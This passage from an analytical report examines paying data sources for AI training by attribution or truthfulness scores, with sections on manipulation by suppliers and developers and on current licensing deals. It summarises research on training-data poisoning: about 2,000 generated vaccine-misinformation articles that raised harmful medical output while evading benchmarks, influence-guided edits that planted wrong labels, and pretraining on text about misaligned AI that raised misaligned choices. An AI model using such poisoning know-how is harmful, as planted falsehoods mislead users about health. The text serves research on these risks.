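Other terms also treat the newspapers as a bundle. Publishers can withdraw their works from future training, but the library's precondition is that the remaining text be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If withdrawals changed that, the library could ask to renegotiate the price or end the agreement. The library must also remove articles named on a list, updated every three months, for reasons such as defamation or data protection. This is the closest thing in the agreement to an accuracy check. Removing an article from the training texts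 does not undo the training of models that the library has already released.

It is unclear how much the newspapers will improve the new models. The National Library of Norway predicts in its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), that access to them will make its published models perform far better. However, the agreement lets the library start from models that others have already trained, and in Mímir, protected text made less difference when training started from Mistral. The agreement also lets either side seek a new price if the assumptions behind it change, so measurements could still affect what the library pays.

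The publishers also obtained protections unrelated to a model's score. According to the National Library of Norway, the licence for the resulting models prohibits users from deliberately recreating the training text. They also may not offer a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the copyright holders. Books may follow, since Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) reports that the two sides have agreed on terms for those too.

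### Text about AI, and planted medical falsehoods

Newspapers and novels each cover thousands of subjects, so if adding or removing them changes a truthfulness score, it is hard to tell what caused the change. Researchers can learn more by adding or removing text on one subject they suspect affects behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this with discussion of AI, to test whether models that learn from stories and articles about treacherous AI come to behave like the AI in them.

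Researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on collections containing different amounts of discussion of AI. For some models they filtered this discussion out, and for others they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI has to choose what to do. The model trained on the ordinary collection chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, filtering out discussion of AI reduced it by less, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased it. The differences shrank after later training but did not disappear.

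This is the kind of pretraining experiment that Vetter and colleagues could not afford for their persona documents. It supports Rosser and Lee's suggestion that a model acquires much of its character before fine-tuning. But the largest improvement came from text the researchers generated, so it does not show that any existing publisher deserves credit. The scenarios also cover misaligned behaviour in general, and a model can choose the right action in a multiple-choice question without being honest elsewhere.

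The filtering result is a problem for anyone who hopes to pay data sources for making models more honest. A newspaper that accurately reports on a chatbot deceiving its users adds to the discussion of badly behaved AI. If such reporting has the same effect as the synthetic documents, its accurate articles could give the newspaper a negative value for honesty.

The closest equivalent for false text is an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025), *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with articles containing medical misinformation written by a language model. They trained models on the altered and unaltered versions, and clinicians checked the models' answers for harmful content without knowing which model had written each one.

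In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Such a small share can matter because most of the other tokens have nothing to do with vaccines. With larger shares, up to 1% of the tokens, the models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the planted articles had not targeted. In both respects, the result resembles emergent misalignment more than the crude model of the 500 influenza pages, in which a claim matters only in proportion to its share of the pages on one question.

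The altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. If the utility function were one of those benchmarks, a website with 2,000 false articles about vaccines would therefore have a value of about zero, even if the valuer could retrain the model without it. To detect the harm, the valuer would have to ask the model about vaccines and have someone with medical knowledge read the answers.

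## How sources can inflate their scores

Researchers who test attribution methods usually treat the training data as fixed. But if suppliers are paid according to their scores, they can raise their payments by changing how they divide, copy or word their documents. Developers can also lower what they owe by changing how they train the model.

### Kinds of manipulation

| What changes | Who can change it | Example |
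|---|---|---|
| Names on the data | Supplier | A publisher splits its archive between two companies, or submits the same articles twice |
| Content of the data | Supplier | A website rewrites its articles to resemble the questions in a truthfulness benchmark |
| Data used in the valuation | Supplier that keeps its data on its own computers | A hospital supplies damaged records for some of the retraining runs |
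| Training run | Developer | A developer trains the model further so that free text gets more of the credit |

In false-name manipulation, a supplier raises its total payment by submitting data under several identities. This method takes the least skill because the supplier doesn't need access to the model or have to change its text.

### Copying and splitting

In the example where newspaper A reports a fact worth 6 points and website B copies it, each has a Shapley value of 3. If B submits a second copy under a new name, B2, the three names share the 6 points equally, so each gets 2. B's owner then receives 4 points instead of 3, and A receives 2 instead of 3, although the model learned nothing from the extra copy. B's owner would get 5.4 points by using nine names, which would leave the newspaper with 0.6. The rumour site C would not gain by copying itself under a second name, because the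 two names would still share the same −3.

Banzhaf values don't remove the incentive if the developer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values. Each of the three names gets 1.5, so B's total stays at 3, but A's value falls to 1.5. B's owner therefore gets two thirds of the money for the fact, just as under Shapley.

A supplier can also gain without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can satisfy both of these conditions in every case:

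1. Every submitted name receives exactly its Shapley value.
2. No supplier can raise its total payment by replacing one name with several.

The proof uses one example. Suppose supplier A has a set of medical questions and supplier B has the answers. The model's score is 1 if it trains on both and 0 otherwise. Whoever joins last gets the whole point, and each supplier joins last in one of the two possible orders, so a rule that meets the first condition must give each of them 1/2. Now A cuts every question in half and submits the halves under two names. The score is 1 only if the model trains on both halves and the answers. Each of the three names joins last in two of the six possible orders, so the same rule must give each name 1/3. A owns two of the names, so its total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the rule violates the second condition.

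Narrowing the theorem to simpler cases would not easily avoid the conflict, because the result holds even in this example, where the score takes only two values and extra data never lower it. Burnat and Davidson conclude that submitted names are the wrong unit for Shapley values when suppliers can choose the names.

The gain from splitting grows with the number of suppliers. When all *n* suppliers are necessary, one that splits into *k* names multiplies its Shapley payment by *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1). With ten suppliers, splitting into three names multiplies the payment by 2.5. The supplier's share of the total payment rises from 10% with one name to 18.2% with two and 25% with three, so each new name adds less than the one before. If each extra name cost 7% of the total payment to register, only the first would be worth buying.

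In most training sets no single source is strictly necessary, and each additional batch of similar text helps less than the previous one. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, show that splitting still pays on average if

*U*(*s* + 3) − 3*U*(*s* + 2) + 3*U*(*s* + 1) − *U*(*s*) > 0,

where *U*(*s*) is the expected score of a model trained on *s* documents. This holds when the benefit of extra data falls quickly at first and more slowly later, which is common in machine learning.

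For example, suppose that one, two and three batches of text give scores of 4, 6 and 7. The expression equals 7 − 18 + 12 − 0 = 1. Source A has two batches and source B has one. A adds 6 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 4.5, and B's is 2.5. If A submits its batches under separate names, the three names are interchangeable and each gets a third of 7, which gives A 4.67 in total and B 2.33.

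The gain is small in this example, but it can be large enough to change a ranking. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands, then calculated how much credit each brand should get for newly generated logos. When they split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10, both brands' shares rose substantially. Google and Sprite even received more credit than Vodafone for logos generated in Vodafone's style.

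### Remedies for false names

Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for every document and paying each supplier the total for its documents. Under this rule, A gets 4.67 in the three-batch example whether it splits or not. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies suitable versions of Shapley's four conditions and a fifth, which requires that a supplier's value not depend on how the others group their data. In the logo experiment, the shares stayed stable after the split.

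This remedy takes a lot of compute, because the number of models to train grows slightly faster than the number of documents. It also assumes that the documents are fixed, but a publisher could respond by cutting each article in two. Lee and colleagues leave open how to stop suppliers from copying.

Burnat and Davidson address copying by crediting clusters of similar data instead of names. Their method, which they call a quotient semivalue, has four steps:

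1. Link documents that appear to be the same, using evidence such as similar text or records of where each document came from.
2. Treat each group of linked documents as a cluster and reduce it to a standard form, for instance by keeping one copy.
3. Calculate Shapley or Banzhaf values with the clusters as contributors.
4. Divide each cluster's value among the names that supplied it.

In the example of the reporter and the copier, the articles from A, B and B2 form one cluster worth 6 points. If the fourth step divides the points equally among the names, each still gets 2, so B still gains from using a second name. To prevent this, the market needs a way to detect that B and B2 have the same owner, or a rule for who owns the one copy that remains. If ownership goes to the earliest publisher, A gets all 6 points.

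The method does better when suppliers copy their own data. Burnat and Davidson simulated eight suppliers with 60 examples each, trained a simple classifier on the data, and let one supplier manipulate its submission. The table shows that supplier's payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Manipulation | Shapley by name | Banzhaf by name | Shapley by cluster of similar data | Shapley by true owner |
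|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three names, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Some labels falsified | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Clustering cut the payment for copying from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96, so the supplier was slightly better off being honest. It had no effect on a split without copies. If a newspaper submits its politics and sports pages through two companies, the two sets of articles share little text, so clustering can't distinguish them from the work of two independent publishers. Detecting the split requires other evidence, such as company registers, bank accounts or licence documents. The last column assumes that the market knows who owns every supplier, which is easier to approximate if the market pays only registered companies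 with known owners.

The Banzhaf column looks better than it is. Banzhaf values do not add up to the total score, and Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling them to a fixed budget can bring back the incentive for sources to split.

Clustering also introduces the risk of merging unrelated suppliers. When Burnat and Davidson linked all data with a similarity above 0.85, where 1 means identical, a supplier that split into three names received 1.84 times its honest payment, compared with 1.60 times with no defence. The loose threshold had merged data from independent suppliers, and the supplier's extra names gave it a larger share of the merged clusters. In a separate test with copying, they randomly linked unrelated data with a probability of 40%, and dividing payment equally within clusters then gave the manipulator 2.46 times the honest amount.

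The thresholds that work depend on the kind of data. The defence worked at 0.90 and above for photographs, but for news articles it worked at 0.90 and below and failed at 0.95 and above. The near-copies in these tests were original examples with small random changes to their numerical features, so the results do not show how well clustering would catch an article that a language model had paraphrased. Catching paraphrases might need a looser threshold, which would also be more likely to group a copied article with one by a newspaper that had confirmed the story independently.

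### Changing the content

A supplier that knows how the developer measures truthfulness can tailor its content to the test. The developer can make this harder by keeping its test questions secret, but that doesn't prevent every way of manipulating content.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied suppliers who try to inflate their scores without seeing the test questions, the other suppliers' data or the attribution scores. In their simulated market, suppliers receive an equal payment for each of the 100 training examples that most influence each test case. The attacking supplier contributes regularly, so it can learn from one version of the model before submitting data for the next. It makes small changes to real examples, using one of two methods. In the first, it plans the changes using its own models, trained on similar data. In the second,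 it needs only the predictions of the developer's existing model and exploits the tendency of attribution methods to give unusual examples high influence.

The manipulated examples earned between 185% and 644% of what the originals would have earned. The models were small: logistic regression, three kinds of neural network that classify images, and NanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare. For NanoGPT, the researchers changed well under 1% of the training passages, and those passages' share of the payments rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. In most cases, the gains depended on planning the changes. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on payments for handwritten digits. For ResNet-18, the largest image model, random changes raised payments by about a third, while planned changes roughly doubled them.

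One possible defence is to calculate how far a score could move if the data changed slightly and to ignore differences smaller than that. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives guaranteed limits on that movement, but reports that the straightforward version could not certify any pairwise ranking in a deep network.

### Misreporting during the valuation

In federated learning, organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each hospital in a group, for example, trains the model on its own patient records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server. The server cannot inspect the records, so a hospital can train the joint model on one dataset and use another in the valuation.

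Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* how a source can inflate its score. Suppose a hospital has records of heart patients and cancer patients. To find the leave-one-out value of the cancer records, the server asks for a training run without them. The hospital supplies damaged heart records for this run, so the model does badly and the cancer records appear extremely valuable. The attack also works on Shapley values. Good model performance raises the hospital's value for some subsets of the data and lowers it for others, so the hospital supplies good records for the first kind and damaged records for the second.

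In experiments with three participants and three types of joint training, one participant's Shapley value rose by 106% to 210%. Its leave-one-out value rose more than 500-fold in one case, mainly because that value was close to zero when the participant was honest. Its Beta Shapley value, another semivalue, rose by at most 16%.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each participant's total value from training runs in which every participant contributes either all of its data or none. A second calculation uses runs with part of a participant's data, but only to divide that total among the participant's datasets. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in their experiments. They also prove that honesty is a participant's best strategy under this rule if the participant believes its real data would produce the best model.

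Truth-Shapley treats each participant as a single unit, and rules of this kind reward a company for splitting in two. To discourage splitting, Lee and colleagues recommend a rule that adds up the values of individual documents, which makes misreporting profitable. A market therefore has to decide which manipulation is the bigger risk. Publishers that hand over their text cannot swap it during the valuation, so the rule that resists splitting is the better choice for them.

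Participants can also inflate their scores during joint training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one participant adds a small amount of generated data to cover categories missing from its own data. The attack consistently raised that participant's measured contribution across several datasets, models and valuation methods. The joint model remained as accurate as before, and checks for abnormal parameter changes did not detect the manipulation. For example, a hospital that had never treated a rare disease might get credit for covering it by adding generated cases.

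### When the developer trains for the score

A developer that calculates the values can choose a favourable utility function, as Diehl and Wilson showed. Even if someone else chooses the function and does the calculation, the developer controls the model.

In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) consider a developer who colludes with one supplier and adjusts the model's parameters to move a chosen training example to the top of the influence ranking, with little change in accuracy. They tested this on logistic regressions that classified images using features from an existing neural network. On three datasets, they moved between 64% and 88% of the chosen examples to first place while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. With larger losses allowed, the highest success rate was 94%. Just giving the chosen example more weight in training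 never moved it to first place.

The attack is possible because many models make nearly the same predictions, and different examples can be influential in each of them. Yadav and colleagues prove that some examples cannot reach the top of the influence ranking, whatever the model's parameters. As defences, they suggest that the developer could provide a cryptographic proof that it trained the model as agreed, or an auditor could check that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as influence functions assume. This check would be of little use for large language models, because honest developers also stop training before they reach a minimum.

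*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models, but in this one the developer tried to reduce what it owed. The researchers trained a NanoGPT model with 11 million parameters on 20 books, treating five as free and the other 15 as the work of authors who were owed money. For each generated text, an independent valuer with access to the real data and the real model ranked the training passages, and the payment was split equally among the top 1,000. The valuer used either TRAK or LoGra, the method from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*.

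The developer did not know which attribution method the valuer used. It fine-tuned the model on the authors' books and, in some versions, also used "unlearning" to make the model worse at predicting the free books. The table shows averages over five ways of dividing the books. The last column shows how often a language-model judge matched the generated text to the book the prompt came from.

| Further training | Fall in authors' pay (TRAK) | Fall in authors' pay (LoGra) | Next characters predicted correctly in authors' books | Style matched to the right book |
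|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | 9.1% | 6.9% | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with weak unlearning of free books | 35.8% | 15.3% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with strong unlearning of free books | 62.5% | 16.7% | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Payments to the authors fell even as the model became better at imitating them, because attribution scores depend on the size of a passage's gradient. Once the model has learned a passage well, its loss and gradient on that passage are small, so the passage appears less influential. Unlearning raises the loss and gradient on the free books, so they appear more influential.

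The 62.5% cut is weak evidence of what a company would do, because few would accept a model that had lost so much accuracy. Fine-tuning alone cut pay much less, and it also lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned the authors' books too closely. The experiment used one very small model and two attribution methods. Still, developers normally fine-tune on valuable text, so they could reduce an author's pay this way without intending to, and an outsider could hardly prove intent.

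Wang and colleagues exploited the same weakness from the supplier's side by making passages harder for the model to predict. A passage can be hard to predict because it reports something new, but also because it is oddly written or false. Methods that ignore gradient size, such as TrackStar, might help, but Keating and colleagues did not test any.

### Effects on truthfulness

Splitting an archive between two companies changes only how the money is divided, because the developer still trains the same model on the same documents. Misreporting during a valuation also leaves the existing model unchanged, but it can make the next one worse if the developer uses the scores to choose data. In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a model trained on the two datasets with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5% accurate after the manipulation. With the top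 eight datasets, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Copying can directly affect a model's truthfulness by giving more weight to the copied source's claims, whether or not they are true. If 10 of newspaper A's 100 reports contain errors and B submits copies of all 100 under each of three names, the training set contains each error four times. The clustering method removes the extra copies when it calculates payments, but Burnat and Davidson note that the copies can still influence the final model unless the developer also removes them from the training data.

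Falsehoods that the test detects should lower a supplier's pay. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the supplier that falsified some of its labels got only 57% of what it would have earned with honest labels. But a supplier could add falsehoods that the test misses, such as the planted articles about vaccines, to an otherwise useful archive without losing pay. Some suppliers, such as governments that write propaganda for models to train on, may not care about the payment.

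Changes to content are a more serious risk, because the tools that find influential documents can also show how to alter them. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to plan small edits to 100 of the 45,000 images that trained a classifier. The edits were meant to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label to a particular image. The probability of that label rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the label became the classifier's first choice in 37% of cases, up from 10%. None of the edited images had to show the intended mistake, so a filter that looks for false examples could miss them. The effects on small language models were much weaker, and the method mostly strengthened tendencies the models already had.

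Unlearning is probably the most direct threat to truthfulness, because it changes the model that people use. Text that developers can use for free can include public health advice and other official information. If payment depended on gradient-based scores, a developer could save money by making its model worse at predicting such text, and the model might then give less accurate answers about health. Keating and colleagues used novels and plays and did not measure truthfulness, so nobody has yet shown how large this effect would be.

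## How AI companies pay for content now

In late 2026, most AI companies pay publishers either a fixed sum for access to a collection or an amount that depends on how the companies use the publisher's text when answering questions. Few pay according to a publisher's attribution score, and a publisher gains from inflating that score only if someone pays by it.

Payment by use relies on search. When a user asks about influenza, many AI services first search for relevant web pages and add passages from them to the model's input, so that the model can base its answer on them. Developers call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. An article can therefore affect an answer by having shaped the model's parameters during training or by being added to the input, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

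### Flat fees

The largest deals are mostly fixed payments for access over a limited time. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's with Google, worth $60 million a year. Norway also pays a flat fee for newspaper text. Some smaller deals set a price per item, such as $5,000 for each HarperCollins book, which the publisher splits equally with the author.

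The parties agree on these prices in advance, so the payment does not depend on what the model learns. The price is $5,000 whether a history book is accurate or unreliable. Buyers can hardly price accuracy beforehand, because they cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox.

The company that signs the deal also often keeps the money. Of the 24 major deals examined, only seven paid the people who created the data. One exception is the French newspaper Le Monde, which gives its journalists 25% of the revenue.

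Training rights are becoming less central to these agreements. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) draws on a record of 99 deals kept by Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By Kelly's count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals, and the use of content in AI answers is catching up. This comparison may overstate the decline, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly does not expect developers to stop buying training data.

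Some newer deals compensate publishers partly by sending them customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a quote-request button inside the AI's answers, so a user's search for a plumber can bring Yelp business. Yelp's gain depends on what its users buy, which has little to do with how its reviews affected the model.

### Charging by page, use or revenue

In November 2026, Prebid, which maintains open-source software for advertising auctions, published a guide that divides AI payments into four models. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail.

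| Model | What the AI company pays for | Does payment follow influence on the trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per access | Each page its crawler downloads | No, it follows downloads |
| Pay per use | Each permitted use, such as summarising or displaying a page | No, it follows use |
| Revenue share | A contribution to its product, by its own measure | Only if that measure does |
| Direct deal | Rights set out in a contract with the publisher | Not if the fee is flat |

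Pay per access is the easiest to check, because the publisher's own server records every download. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, lets those sites charge crawlers $0.001 or more per page. At the minimum price, the 520 influenza pages in the earlier example would cost 52 cents, including 50 cents for the false pages.

The price is the same whatever the company does with the page afterwards. Suppose the company stores one of the 20 correct pages and uses it in 10,000 answers. The publisher earns a tenth of a cent for the download, but would earn $10 if the same price applied to each use.

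ProRata runs an answer service for news and, on its website, promises content partners 50% of revenue. The service credits the articles it retrieves for an answer, so payments would depend on that use rather than on training. Wührl and colleagues describe ProRata's agreement with a collective that represents 99% of Danish news industry organisations. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

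### Google's pilot and the Internet Licensing Collective

Google is testing a programme that pays publishers based on its own estimate of their content's value. Google pays a publisher when it judges that the publisher's content "significantly" contributed to an AI response, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The programme covers the Gemini assistant and the AI answers in Google's search engine. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the programme has appealed more to small and medium-sized ones than to large ones.

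This differs from data valuation because the contribution is to an answer, not to a model's training. Google told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot concerns content it uses for grounding. Participating publishers see a monthly payment on a dashboard but get no detailed explanation of how Google calculates it. They therefore cannot tell whether Google compares answers with and without their pages, measures how closely an answer resembles a page, or does something else.

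Google also pays for content without estimating its contribution. Markham Erickson's *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a company statement, reports that Google pays more than 5,500 European publications for displaying their material in search results. Google also buys access to specialised non-public content, including educational material.

The Internet Licensing Collective (formerly RSL), a publisher-run nonprofit, discloses more about its rules. Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that it launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its co-founder Doug Leeds said the internet does not need "another black-box payment experiment". Like Kopinor in Norway, the collective negotiates for many owners at once. According to the Reuters Institute, this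 would spare AI developers from signing hundreds of thousands of separate agreements.

Yahoo is the collective's first licensee, for its AI search engine, Scout. Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, according to Guaglione's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (2026), but neither side has disclosed the amount. RSL Collective's *The Collective Rights Platform for the AI-first Internet* already listed Yahoo as a supporter of the collective, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand than one with an unconnected buyer would be.

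The collective considers whether Yahoo used a text for grounding, retrieved it or displayed it, and whether the answer credited the publisher, when it divides the money. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab note on the deal, quotes an example in which a publisher whose text helps check a fact might earn less than the Associated Press would for election results that the answer displays and credits. A text that prevents an error may not visibly appear in the answer, so publishers could earn less under this rule for some of the text that improves accuracy most.

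Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate is based partly on the value of training data. Guaglione reports that the firm's model uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of training data. Even if training data are worth that much, a rule that divides money according to use in answers would not necessarily pay the sources that supplied the most valuable training text.

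### Why use is easier to measure

A service that counts uses only has to record which pages it placed in the model's input and which it displayed or credited. Estimating a source's influence on the trained model requires access to the model's training data and parameters, and far more computation.

Yahoo's answer engine, Scout, mainly runs on Anthropic's Claude and uses a Microsoft service to find web pages, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo can log the pages Scout retrieves, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to find out which documents shaped Claude.

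The causal effect of a retrieved page is easier to test than that of a training source because the test doesn't require retraining the model. The service can generate answers with and without the page in the input and compare them. Because answers vary between attempts, a reliable comparison may take several of each.

A simple log doesn't measure that effect, though. It records the same use whether the model relied on the page, already knew the fact, or misrepresented the page it cites. Wührl and colleagues ask whether a source should get less credit when the model could have answered from its training.

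Payment by use also leaves most contributions to training unpaid. If the model answers the influenza question without searching, the log records no pages, even though the 20 correct pages may have helped it answer. These pages can also help when the service does search, for example if training on them taught the model to reject a false page in the results. Their publishers would earn nothing for this unless a separate licence covered training.

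### The Shapley Royalty Share

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying copyright owners by their influence on training. The method starts with something the finished model has generated, such as a picture or a paragraph. It then asks how likely models trained on different combinations of the owners' data would have been to generate the same thing. The utility of a set of owners *S* is

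*U*(*S*) = log [ *p*(output, trained on *S*) ÷ *p*(output, trained only on public-domain data) ].

The method computes each owner's Shapley value from these utilities and replaces negative values with zero. It then divides each value by the total to get that owner's share of the royalty.

The utility does not measure whether an answer is true. Suppose a model writes "Antibiotics cure influenza". A model trained only on public-domain text gives this sentence a probability of 0.01. Adding a health website that supports the claim raises the probability to 0.08, adding a medical publisher that denies it lowers it to 0.005, and adding both gives 0.04. With base-2 logarithms, the utilities are 3 for the website, −1 for the publisher and 2 for both. In either order, the website adds 3 and the publisher subtracts 1. The publisher's negative value is then set to zero, so the website receives the whole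 royalty for the false answer.

The publisher would probably earn the royalty if the model gave the correct answer instead. The rule therefore pays sources for the kind of output that users request and the model produces. It may indirectly favour accurate sources if people mostly buy accurate answers, but it would also pay the sources that made a popular falsehood likely.

The paper tests the method on images by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on every combination of four painters' works and, separately, of four brands' logos. The owners whose style an image most resembled received the highest shares. When the prompt asked for a mixture of Van Gogh and Monet, the method credited both.

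In another test, the prompts asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four owners had supplied. The shares were nearly equal, and the paper presents this as evidence that the method avoids disproportionate payments. However, dividing each contribution by the total hides how small the contributions may be. Four owners who each add 0.01 to the utility get 25% each, as they would if each added 10. Unless the developer also adjusts the total royalty, it pays the full amount for an image to which the owners' data contributed almost nothing.

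An exact calculation for four owners requires 16 models, including one trained only on other data. It would be impossible for the 3,000 brands in the Internet Licensing Collective. The paper suggests sampling the orders in which owners' data is added (as Ghorbani and Zou do), fine-tuning one model on each owner's data in turn, and calculating royalties for only a fraction of the outputs. According to the paper, the method should work best with a handful of owners, because a small owner's share would be mostly insignificant and noisy. The paper also acknowledges that an owner could raise its share by copying data.

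The same approach could determine how much of the revenue the developer keeps. The paper adds the developer as another contributor, without whom every combination of data is worth nothing. If each owner adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the developer's Shapley value is half the total. Overlap between the owners' data raises the developer's share above half, because owners with similar data can substitute for one another but not for the developer.

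### Attribution products for images and music

Some companies already sell training attribution as a basis for payment, mostly for images and music. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed data, says its system measures how each item in its training catalogue affected a generated image. According to Publishers Weekly, a Bria executive told a publishing forum that the system guides payments to data partners, but gave no figure for the system's accuracy.

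The Swedish royalty organisation STIM offers a licence for training AI on music. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes how the licence relies on Sureel, a startup whose technology calculates how much a training example influences a model's output. The first licensee was Songfox, a music-generation company.

Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026. According to The AI Musicpreneur, Sureel splits each track into component parts and traces how models use them in training and generation. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* reports that Sureel announced a partnership in July with the distributor Symphonic, whose clients can choose to license their recordings, compositions and lyrics. Warner says Sureel will remain a stand-alone platform, but the deal gives Warner ownership of a company that helps divide credit between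 its own catalogue and its competitors'. Diehl and Wilson's results on choosing a favourable utility are a good reason to have an outsider check the calculation.

Musical AI, another startup, also says it tracks which inputs contribute to an output. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide instead divide payments by how much data each owner supplied. An owner that supplied 10% of the data would get about 10% of the money, even if the model learned nothing from its songs.

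SourceAudio's president, Drew Silverstein, calls attribution "flawed in AI" and prefers a negotiated price at the point of training, in comments quoted by Jaybird Communications' *IEEE Spectrum*. The law firm Venable (2026) argues against one-time payments for music and notes that royalty systems have long relied on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. An AI royalty system might therefore work with imperfect scores if owners trust them.

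Bria, Sureel and Musical AI appear to have published no comparison between their scores and the results of retraining, so it is hard to know whether the scores measure a counterfactual effect or something closer to similarity. Valent, a company that detects the use of content in training, quotes up to 98% confidence about whether a model was trained on a given item, but this figure does not cover how much the item changed the model.

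### What a payment scheme has to specify

Wührl and colleagues propose that the affected groups negotiate the purpose of attribution before anyone chooses a method. Their framework has three steps:

1. Identify who has a stake in a particular use of AI, such as answering questions about the news.
2. Agree on what attribution should achieve.
3. Decide what kind of content earns credit, what counts as a link to a source, and how to rank sources when there are too many to show.

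The second step can be difficult even when everyone says they want accurate answers. In their example of a fact-checking service, creators want the service to quote them directly so that it doesn't misrepresent them, while users prefer a simple generated answer. Users also want it to be free, and creators want a share of the revenue.

For the third step, they distinguish three criteria for crediting a source: whether the output resembles its text, whether its text causally influenced the model, and whether the developer used the text at all. The Shapley Royalty Share uses causal influence. Wührl and colleagues suggest that a service could also combine criteria, for example by paying every author for training and adding a small payment when an output closely resembles an unusual passage.

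Their ranking rules favour rare content over common knowledge and the oldest source over later copies. In the earlier example, newspaper A would rank ahead of website B, which copied its report. However, these rules can also favour falsehoods, such as a rumour that C invented, because it is rare and C is its oldest source. A correct statement about antibiotics may be too common to earn any credit. To pay for truthfulness, a service would also have to check whether statements are true.

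None of the schemes described here is known to pay sources for making a trained model more truthful. The closest is Google's pilot for websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI responses through grounding, which Erickson describes in his statement without explaining how Google measures factuality. If Google checks only that an answer agrees with the page, one of the false influenza pages could qualify.

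A stricter test would measure how much a page improves the accuracy of the answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of medical questions correctly without a publisher's pages in its input, and 90% with them. The pages add 30 percentage points. But if the developer had already trained the model on those pages and it answered 90% correctly without searching, adding them to the input might not improve its accuracy. The publisher would then earn nothing under this test, because its text had already made the model more accurate.

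## Whether paying by truthfulness score would make models more honest

Suppose AI companies paid each publisher according to how much its text raised a model's truthfulness score. Accurate publishers would earn more and could afford to produce more, careless ones would have a reason to check their facts, and models trained on the results should mislead people less. This argument for a market in truthfulness depends on five premises:

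1. The score measures truthfulness and not general usefulness.
2. The score is accurate enough to rank sources.
3. Suppliers can raise their scores only by supplying truer text.
4. Buyers want truthful models enough to pay for them.
5. A model's honesty depends mainly on the text that developers license.

If only the last premise is false, the market could still make models more accurate, but a model that asserts things it represents as false would probably keep doing so.

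### What the score measures

Developers can design a score that leaves out most other qualities, for example by using the margin between true and false answers or the question pairs that Namjoo and colleagues cleaned. They can also pay for fluency separately, so that a well-written rumour site earns nothing from the truthfulness budget.

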